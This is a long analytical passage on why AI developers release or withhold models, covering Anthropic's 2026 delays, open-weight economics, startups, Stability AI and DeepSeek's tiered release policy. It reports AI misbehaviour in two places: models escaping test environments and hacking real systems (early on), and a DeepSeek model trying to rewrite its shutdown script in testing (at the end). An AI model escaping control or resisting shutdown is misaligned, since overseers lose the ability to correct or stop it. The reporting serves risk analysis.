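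Labs also have a reputation to protect with investors and staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told potential shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how recruitment can reward care. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

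This is Amodei's account of his own company. Mowshowitz objects that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice that had little to do with the decision, which would give other employers a false idea of what matters to recruits. A reputation for safety also gives critics something to attack. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against the use of AI to build more capable AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. A lab that recruits people by promising to be careful could lose them if they stop believing the promise.

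The labs share part of their reputation, so one disaster could damage all of them, as the accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole American nuclear industry. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also describes a broad voter backlash against AI in the November elections. The leader of the House Democrats had promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority.

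Each lab has only a limited reason to prevent a loss that all the labs would share. If a disaster would cost three labs $1 trillion apiece, each lab counts only its own $1 trillion, rather than the full $3 trillion, when it decides how long to test. A rival's failure may even bring a lab new customers, unless the public blames the whole industry.

### The pressure to launch

People who build the models describe pressure against caution. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

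In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. In the filing, Anthropic also treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. The company makes a profit, but it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about 12 years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. It can therefore meet its commitments comfortably only if it keeps growing fast.

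OpenAI is under more financial strain, since its adjusted operating loss in the same quarter was larger than its revenue. Evans and Gilpatric found that firms take less care when lack of profit threatens their survival. This may apply to OpenAI, although investors have so far covered its losses. Google is under the least financial strain of the three because its parent company has large profitable businesses outside AI. A late model would not threaten its survival, and a disaster could hurt those other businesses too. On finances alone, Google has the strongest reason to wait, but it also has a reason to hurry because chatbots compete with its search engine.

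Interviews with AI researchers suggest that competition can push labs either to release a model or to hold it back. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

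Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models for their own use, 4 expected a public release, and 6 thought it would depend. The most common reason for expecting a release was financial pressure, which came up in 10 of the 25 interviews. One participant, a startup founder, said "Holding a model back is expensive" and pointed out that labs have to show investors growing revenue to raise billions more each year.

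Those who expected companies to keep such models internal mostly gave commercial reasons as well. Participants cited competitive advantage in 12 interviews, since a lab that sells a tool for AI research also helps its rivals catch up. They cited limited computing power in 10, since computers serving customers cannot also run the lab's own research. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million. Participants raised concerns about security or the spread of capabilities in only 6 interviews.

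The sample is small, and people who agreed to be interviewed may hold stronger views on the subject than those who declined. The counts also show how often a subject came up, not how much weight each person gave it. Still, the interviews give reason to doubt that withholding a model shows caution. A lab may keep its best model from the public but use it heavily inside the company, where, as one participant warned, outsiders learn less about it. It could also sell weaker versions and keep the full version for itself. Withholding a model is evidence of caution only if the lab also tests it carefully or limits its own use.

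### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic's decisions in late 2026 help show how much delay a leading lab will accept. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. It had found that its misuse classifiers, programs that screen a model's use for signs of abuse, were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called such delays costly.

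The pause is strong evidence of release caution, since Anthropic gave up sales of new models to improve their safeguards. The limit on employees' use is further evidence, because the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to keep powerful models for their own work. But Anthropic sets the standard its classifiers must meet and decides when they have met it, so it can end the pause whenever the commercial cost becomes too high.

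In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The model did not yet exist, although some news reports described the delay as a pause in releasing it. Customers could keep using the current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well it behaves as people intend. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens who had already moved.

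Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) also reports this remark in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, six weeks would be about half of that lead.

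Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, expect the delay to have a much smaller effect than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues while the training run waits, so the run can presumably use whatever researchers find in the meantime.

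The group expected more from another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland reports the following median estimates of how far waiting periods would push back two milestones, if developers kept to them throughout a period of rapid AI progress:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
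|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and they measure when capabilities arrive, not how safe the models are. Six weeks of security work could make the weights harder to steal even if it hardly slows AI progress. But the estimate for the training run weakens Amodei's description of the delay as a large sacrifice. If research makes up nearly all the lost time, Anthropic has given up much less than six weeks of its lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

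Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement and closed up 15.9%. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that extra care would protect the company's value. But rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. Still, it shows that a lab can announce a delay without an immediate fall in its share price.

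### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

Some critics suspect that Anthropic's caution is marketing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to what Anthropic would give up by moving researchers to safety work. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing what Anthropic had planned for November.

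Anthropic's behaviour doesn't entirely fit the suspicion. Mowshowitz read its October filing as saying that any slowdown would have to involve the whole industry, yet a month later the company announced that it had unilaterally delayed a training run. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

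A second charge is that Anthropic asks for safety rules because they would hold back its competitors. Labs that sell hosted access stand to benefit when lawmakers scrutinize open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say this could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make AI safer instead protect the largest companies. The dispute grew after a Chinese developer released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight AI. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google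 and OpenAI also sell hosted access, so selling it evidently doesn't determine a lab's position on open weights.

In his July 2026 reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals, because it would restrict legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the criminals. He still considered open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones, and he disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might act quickly while a defence took years.

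Amodei instead asked the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they serve its business as well as his stated security aims. The tests would apply to Anthropic's own models too, and Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academic groups. A company that mainly wanted to keep small competitors out would have little reason to support that exemption. But the tests would still apply to the strongest open-weight models, which are the most likely to take Anthropic's customers.

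## Why do some rich companies give their models away?

Some of the companies with the most to lose publish their models' weights. In Trout's view, Meta could almost certainly pay a sudden judgment of $20 billion. Alibaba (2026), the Chinese shopping and cloud computing company, reported $69.9 billion in cash and liquid investments. Both released large open-weight models in 2026, although an open release cannot be undone and most users pay nothing for it. The explanation depends on how a company earns its money as well as how much it has.

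### Free models and paid computing

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Running an AI model takes computing power, so a company that sells chips or cloud computing can profit when models are free, even if another company made them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud company rents out computing for $50 a month per customer, of which $30 is profit. Customers also need a model. The number of customers, in thousands, is 100 minus the total monthly price of computing and model:

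| | Price of model | Total price | Customers | Cloud company's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sells the model | $30 | $80 | 20,000 | $600,000 |
| The cloud company sells its own model | $30 | $80 | 20,000 | $1.2 million |
| The cloud company gives its model away | $0 | $50 | 50,000 | $1.5 million |

These profits exclude training costs and depend on every customer renting computing from this company, but people who download a free model can run it on another company's cloud. If the company could have sold its model for $30, giving it away pays only if at least 40,000 of the 50,000 customers still rent computing from it. If customers would otherwise have bought a rival's model, giving it away pays once 20,000 do. A company whose models trail the best therefore has more reason to publish them. Charging a small fee of $10 would earn more than giving the model away, because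 the company would have 40,000 customers and make $1.6 million.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies in which open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of similar ability.

Income from complements (products used alongside the AI model) mainly affects whether a company releases the model, because in Shavell's basic model of accidents, the gain from release does not change how much a company spends on care.

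If the release in the earlier example, which could cause $10 billion of harm, has open weights, victims may never trace the harm to the developer. A wealthy company that sees only a one-in-five chance of having to pay acts as if it had $2 billion at stake, so it releases the model for any gain above $34 million. It would hold the model back if the model itself would earn $20 million, but release it if publishing would bring in $60 million of extra cloud business. Leaving aside the benefits to users, society gains from the release only if the company gains more than $114 million.

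A large cloud business can also make a company more careful, because its customers might leave after a disaster. The strength of this incentive depends on whether customers would blame the company for what a stranger did with its model.

### What companies gain from openness

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to infer from companies' behaviour what they gain by being open. They studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. For each month, they counted the developers on Hugging Face who had built on each model. They also scored each model's openness from 0 to 1, averaging scores for its weights, licence, training data, design, and how freely others could adapt and run it. All 95 models had downloadable weights, so the study compares more open releases with less open ones and includes no closed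 models.

Their economic model has two stages. The owner of an AI model first decides how open to make it, and other developers then decide which model to build on. Those developers produce training data, find faults and show what users want, all of which helps the owner build a better model next time. Jamison and Yu write the quality of the next model as

*q*′ = *ρq* + *θE* + the effect of its size + chance,

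where *q* is the current model's quality and *E* is the number of developers who have built on it. They estimate *ρ*, the share of quality that carries over, at about 0.51, and *θ* at 0.0005. A hundred more developers would thus raise the next model's quality by 0.05, in a sample where the best model scored 0.575. The estimate of *θ* is uncertain because it rests on only 62 pairs of successive models.

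An owner keeps making its model more open until a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in. Jamison and Yu write this condition as *Y* = *φX*₁ + *νX*₂, where *Y* is the cost of slightly more openness, *X*₁ reflects the extra developers it attracts now, and *X*₂ reflects the improvement in later models. The weights *φ* and *ν* measure how much each is worth to the owner.

They found that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. Later gains had to cover the rest, as better models attracted more developers and paying customers. Qwen was the only one of the four main owners with a short-term gain clearly above zero. This fits the complements argument, since Alibaba can sell cloud computing to developers who adopt its models, while Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

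Openness also attracted fewer extra developers to better models. By Jamison and Yu's estimates, the effect falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43, well above the median of 0.17 but below the best models in the sample. They suggest this is because strong models need so much computing power that few developers can run them on their own machines. If so, companies near the frontier gain less by publishing weights, and they also have more sales to lose.

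Jamison and Yu inferred the long-term gains. They could not observe what openness cost each company, so they chose cost figures that made the companies' actual choices look reasonable, then attributed to future gains much of what short-term income could not explain. If a company published a model on principle or to hurt a rival, this method could count that motive as expected future profit. The costs they considered were commercial, such as imitation by competitors. The study helps explain why companies publish weights, but it does not cover harm to third parties or the care companies take to prevent it.

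### Meta's change of course

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its Llama model only to approved researchers and officials, but within about a week someone leaked them to the public. Björkegren recounts that Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, then published the weights of Llama 2 openly that July. In 2024 Meta explained that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model." *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers' work, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

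In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta might have to be careful about which models it published because of the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta then kept the weights of its Muse Spark models closed. In July 2026 Fast Company Middle East judged in *The AI industry is rallying around open models* that Meta had largely given up on open models and was unlikely to open Muse Spark soon.

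Two weeks later, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a set of smaller open-weight models that can run on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market at the time. It published the Muse Spark 1.2 weights in October as Muse Spark Open. By then Zuckerberg was making a safety argument for openness. In a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), he argued that wide access lets more developers help make models safer, and that leaving powerful models to a few companies working closely with the government is more dangerous.

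Business explains these changes better than safety does. If Meta had closed its models mainly because they were becoming dangerous, it would have had even more reason to keep Muse Spark 1.2 closed than the weaker Llama models. By August 2026, the competition had changed. Nolan notes that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Chinese open-weight models were approaching the American frontier. Meta was also losing the influence Llama had given it. Fortune (2026) put downloads of its models that year at 227 million, compared with 418 million for Google's. A company in that position gives up fewer sales by publishing a model and may win back developers. Zuckerberg may also sincerely believe that concentrated power is the greater danger, even though that belief suits Meta's business.

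Meta did take some care before the release. It reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be open. It also tested for the most severe risks and found that the model met Meta's own thresholds for release. But Meta published the weights with a model card, which summarises the model's test results, and promised the full evaluation report later. If outside experts found a mistake in the full report, it would be too late to stop the release.

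### Alibaba and the value of cloud customers

Alibaba openly treats free models as a way to sell computing. In August 2026, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors through an interpreter that a thriving ecosystem of open models "drives greater demand for our cloud computing services" (StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call). Another Alibaba representative said the company earns about the same gross margin from hosting other developers' models as from hosting its own. Alibaba's cloud business can therefore profit from an open model even if a competitor trained it.

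The cloud business took in $7.1 billion that quarter, 45% more than a year earlier. Open models may not have caused the growth, because customers across the industry wanted more computing than suppliers could provide. During such a shortage, free models may help a cloud company raise prices more than they help it gain customers.

For over a year after starting its top "Max" line in January 2025, Alibaba sold only hosted access to those models while publishing the weights of smaller ones, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on that model's later release. In 2026 it also kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers business the most likely reason. Unlike China's AI startups, Alibaba has ample computing power to serve users, and it can sell other services to those on its cloud. AI Directory, retelling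 a Financial Times report, also described a reorganisation that gave priority to models Alibaba could sell.

In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open Max model. The free version handles only text, while the hosted one also takes images and video and accepts longer inputs. Some large users have to pay. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that companies selling hosted access to the model, or AI work assistants, need a separate licence if their revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months. Before the release, people familiar with Alibaba's plans said it would ask major users for a share of their revenue from the model, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*.

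These terms resemble the small fee in the cloud example. Most developers can use the model for free, while competing cloud companies have to share some of what they earn from it. The terms do little for safety, because criminals can still easily download the weights. When the article on the release appeared, Alibaba had not published a technical report or model card, so outsiders had little evidence of how it had tested the model.

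Business reasons again explain both decisions better than safety concerns do. Alibaba kept one model closed, then opened a stronger one after the Chinese startups Moonshot and Z.ai took the lead in open-weight models. The Chinese government's support for open models may also have contributed. In its statement to investors, Alibaba described the benefits of openness in terms of developers and cloud revenue.

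### Amazon and Nvidia

Amazon runs one of the largest cloud businesses and designs its own AI chips. According to Fast Company Middle East, it is betting heavily on closed AI labs, yet its cloud service also offers Meta's Muse Spark Open for download. Amazon can sell computing to customers whether they use closed or downloadable models.

Nvidia has an even broader interest, because most AI developers train and run their models on its chips. It led the July 2026 letter against restricting open-weight AI, along with Microsoft and Meta. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) explains that Nvidia might want many companies to build and run models because few of them would be large enough to design their own chips. If a handful of giant labs did all the work, they could replace Nvidia's chips with their own or bargain harder over the price. Artzi, a Cornell professor who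 also works for Google DeepMind, sees self-interest on the other side of the debate too, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's high valuations depend on customers continuing to pay for closed models.

But Nvidia's business benefits from nearly any use of AI that takes more computing, whether the models are open or closed. It has invested in the closed lab Safe Superintelligence, and Fast Company Middle East reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion to help OpenAI lease a data centre.

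When Nvidia campaigns for other companies to publish models, it can earn money from the extra computing without paying to test those models or facing most of the blame if one causes harm. That is a reason to give its support little weight as evidence that such releases are safe, but the case for openness doesn't depend on who makes it. Artzi, whose research relies on open models, argues that they can protect privacy and spread power more widely.

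### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Even before it had much to sell, OpenAI gave safety reasons for keeping models closed. It published its first language model, GPT-1, in full. It released GPT-2 in stages, citing concerns such as influence campaigns, and has not released the weights of GPT-3 or its main later models. Björkegren notes that some observers saw a commercial pattern, since the secrecy began as models became useful enough to make money. Both explanations fit, because more capable models are generally more dangerous and more valuable.

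The release of gpt-oss in August 2025 gives clearer evidence of care. Before releasing the models, OpenAI trained versions of them to do harmful tasks and measured what they could do, focusing mainly on biological and cyber risks. An ordinary test would have missed much of the risk because the safeguards would still have been in place.

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the larger gpt-oss model did almost as well as one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other developers' open-weight models performed about as well, and the best models came close to the estimated level of human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing the gpt-oss models could add to biological risk, but they stayed below its threshold for high capability, and it released them.

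OpenAI's decision depended partly on what was already available. Risk researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond existing models and other tools. A single developer can reasonably consider this, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But every open release raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison, so ten releases that each add only a little danger could together add a lot.

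The test also had limits that more spending could not remove. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Someone might later find a better way to misuse gpt-oss, and OpenAI could not recall the model.

Such a test requires specialists who can retrain a large model, experts who can judge its answers, and enough computing power to imitate a capable attacker. OpenAI already had all of these, and a strong closed model for comparison. A small developer might have to hire outsiders or do a weaker test. The expense is unlikely to deter a company as rich as Meta, Alibaba or Amazon, because retraining a model usually costs far less than training it from scratch. Such a company may lose more if the results are bad and it has to give up the release.

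## What does a young company lose if a release goes wrong?

A young company that abandons a release after bad test results may lose its best chance of surviving, while a rich company loses one product. The young company also has less to lose from a disaster, because it will probably fail anyway.

### A company that will probably fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a startup has enough money for one more year. If it succeeds it will be worth $1 billion, and otherwise its owners lose everything. It can publish its model now after a few quick checks, or spend three months testing while rivals catch up. A disaster would close the company and do $2 billion of harm to other people.

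| | Quick release | Tested release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if there is no disaster | 20% | 12% |
| Chance of disaster | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average value to the owners | $190 million | $119 million |
| Average harm to others | $100 million | $10 million |

The owners gain $71 million on average from the quick release, although it makes a disaster ten times as likely. The better chance of success is worth $80 million to them. The extra danger costs them only about $9 million, because even with a quick release and no disaster, the startup would fail four times out of five. The extra harm to others averages $90 million, which is more than the owners gain.

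If the company were already sure to be worth $1 billion, the same extra danger would cost its owners $45 million. They would also have less reason to hurry, since the company would not need the publicity to survive. Shavell's model of limited assets explains why the startup ignores most of the harm.

A young company's investors may encourage it to release despite the risk. Venture capital funds invest in many startups, expect a few large successes to pay for the failures, and cannot lose more than they put in. Founders and staff have more at stake personally. They can easily find other jobs if the startup runs out of money, but a notorious disaster could damage their reputations for years.

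A successful release can bring a small company more attention than it could buy. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history after DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released its R1 model in January 2025. Users liked R1 because it was free, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, though it was not the best model for every task.

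### Too few chips to serve everyone

A young company may also publish weights because it cannot meet the demand for its model. Suppose a million people want to use the model, but the company has only enough chips to serve 100,000 of them, at a monthly profit of $10 each. If it publishes the weights, other cloud companies can serve the rest. The developer loses no income as long as 100,000 people still prefer its service, though it may no longer have the option of charging the high price that scarcity would allow.

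If the developer had enough chips to serve all one million customers, it could earn $10 million a month from hosted access. Publishing the weights would then cost it $5 million a month if half of the customers moved to other providers. A company's commercial reason to keep its models closed therefore grows as it obtains more computing power, whatever it thinks about safety.

Meinhardt and colleagues report that DeepSeek and two other Chinese startups, Moonshot and Z.ai, have much less computing power than companies such as Alibaba. They link this shortage, which American export controls worsened, to the startups' focus on efficient designs and a single leading model. A shortage also makes it harder to spare chips for safety tests, because the same chips are needed for training and for paying customers.

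### Firms that adapt other companies' models

The smallest developers download an open-weight model, train it a little further on their own data, and publish or sell the result. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

A young company that modifies another developer's published model may have only a few employees and some rented computing power. It can close after a disaster and start again under another name, so self-interest gives it almost no reason to be careful about harm to third parties. Its changes can unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. The original developer's tests do not cover those changes, and the company may have no one who can test for dangerous abilities. However, it usually adds little to what the original model could already do, so the original developer's decision to publish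 matters more.

A well-funded young company, by contrast, can have a lot to lose. Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion, before it had released a model of its own. Investors were paying mostly for its people and prospects. A disaster could destroy that value, even though victims could not collect most of it in court.

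Some young companies in this position have published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including the startups Magic and Cohere and large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the French company Mistral are not on the list. Mistral and Z.ai had promised to publish one when they signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. So although a valuation gives a young company something to protect, it does not ensure that the company publishes a safety policy.

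### What Stability AI gained and lost

Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, shows how little a young company may lose from the harm its release makes possible. University researchers in Munich and the startup Runway developed it with computing power from Stability AI, a little-known London company. Stability published the weights in August 2022, when people could use the best-known competing model, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, only through a hosted service. Two months later Stability announced that it had raised $101 million, reportedly at a valuation of $1 billion.

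By then Stability had begun to hesitate, and it held back version 1.5, explaining that regulators and the public wanted it to do more to prevent illegal use. But the delay couldn't prevent the release, because Runway, another small company, also had the model and could publish it without Stability's consent. Runway did so that October. Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down, then withdrew the request.

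*The problem with DeepSeek*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, says people discovered after the release that version 1.5 could generate images of child sexual abuse. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a large public dataset used to train the model contained more than 1,000 confirmed images of such abuse. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, but copies still circulate widely. Stability had filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022, but many users complained and kept using the older version.

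The best-known lawsuits against Stability were about copyright. The photo agency Getty Images and a group of artists sued in early 2023 over the use of their pictures in training. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of Getty's claims, finding only limited trade mark infringement. Getty and the artists had lawyers and could point to their own work, but a child whose photograph someone has turned into abuse imagery may never learn which model the person used.

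Stability nearly failed, mainly because its computing bills far exceeded its revenue. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and new investors rescued the company that June. The lawsuits added costs and may have worried investors. Still, the release had brought Stability $101 million within two months, and the worst harm fell on people who had no easy way to make the company pay for it. A startup considering only its own interests would have found little in this history to discourage a quick release.

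### Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral

Companies that publish their models' weights give several reasons for doing so. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at Chinese labs see open releases as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Many also argue that wide access sustains a community of developers whose work leads to further progress. After Moonshot published its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, one of its engineers wrote that the first reason was reputation, since a hosted service alone would have attracted far less attention. The engineer also valued outside developers' help and thought that openness forced Moonshot to build a better model, because others could check its results.

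Competitors' releases add to the pressure. If a rival's model is free, fewer developers will try a closed one from a company they have never heard of. The Chinese search company Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, even though its chief executive had been one of the country's strongest advocates of closed models. Moonshot and Z.ai have much less money than Baidu and fewer other products to sell, so being ignored would hurt them more.

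Mistral gave a more political reason when it published its first model in September 2023, five months after its founding. It argued that models developed with community support were the best protection against censorship and bias. It also released a chat version, which it noted had no moderation mechanisms. By December investors valued the company at about $2 billion. In February 2024 it sold access to its new leading model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. It later returned to publishing its best models, and Mistral Large 3 was among the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2025.

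Mistral may believe its political argument, but the argument applied to Mistral Large as much as to the first model. Keeping Mistral Large closed makes more sense commercially, because by then Mistral had investors and a product that businesses would pay for. None of the reasons these companies gave concerns how carefully they test a model. Reputation could encourage testing if the developers who download models cared about safety reports. But those developers can judge a model's abilities within hours, and its dangers to other people rarely affect their choice.

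### DeepSeek's earlier releases

Unlike a typical struggling startup, DeepSeek did not need each release to win over investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's early work. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that openness was more a matter of culture than of business, and that it earned a company respect and helped attract talented people.

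DeepSeek's licences became more permissive as its models improved. The licence for its V3 model in December 2024 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. R1, released a month later, came with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

DeepSeek's safety reporting was thin. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted it among the Chinese companies whose safety promises resembled those of Western developers. Yet the paper DeepSeek published with R1 that month reported no safety tests. A later version, published in *Nature* that September, included them, but by then the weights had been public for eight months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a November comparison of eight developers, lists a safety framework for each of the five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

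The criticism grew with V3.2, which DeepSeek released in December 2025 and described as only slightly behind the best American models. *Transformer* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the document describing the model. DeepSeek might have run tests and kept the results private, and *Transformer* thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. It still called skipping the tests irresponsible, because a developer that does not test cannot know when a model has become dangerous, and cannot withdraw the weights once others find out.

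### The policy of 3 December 2026

A year later DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy for managing severe risks. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but for the first time set out when it would withhold them. The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, by the technology journalist 程 (2026).

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. In each area DeepSeek first tests what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then compares the model with two reference groups. One consists of open-weight models that anyone can download. The other contains the world's leading models, including closed ones that people can use only through hosted access. The comparison puts the model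 in one of three tiers:

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | Further analysis, stricter safeguards and approval by a committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading models | All of this, and a documented safety margin |

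TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for each risk area. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore reach L3 if it is exceptionally good at hacking.

For L2 and L3, DeepSeek must carry out a "red-line analysis" to judge how close the model comes to a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. It takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five red lines across the four risk areas, according to the news site 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), and each depends on where people use the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. If a red line were set at guiding an amateur through every step of making a weapon, a model that could guide the amateur through all but one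 easy step would not cross it. But the model would have almost no safety margin, so DeepSeek could not publish its weights under the L3 rule.

DeepSeek must also test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that when Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the filters and 12% with them. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, which was published in November 2026.

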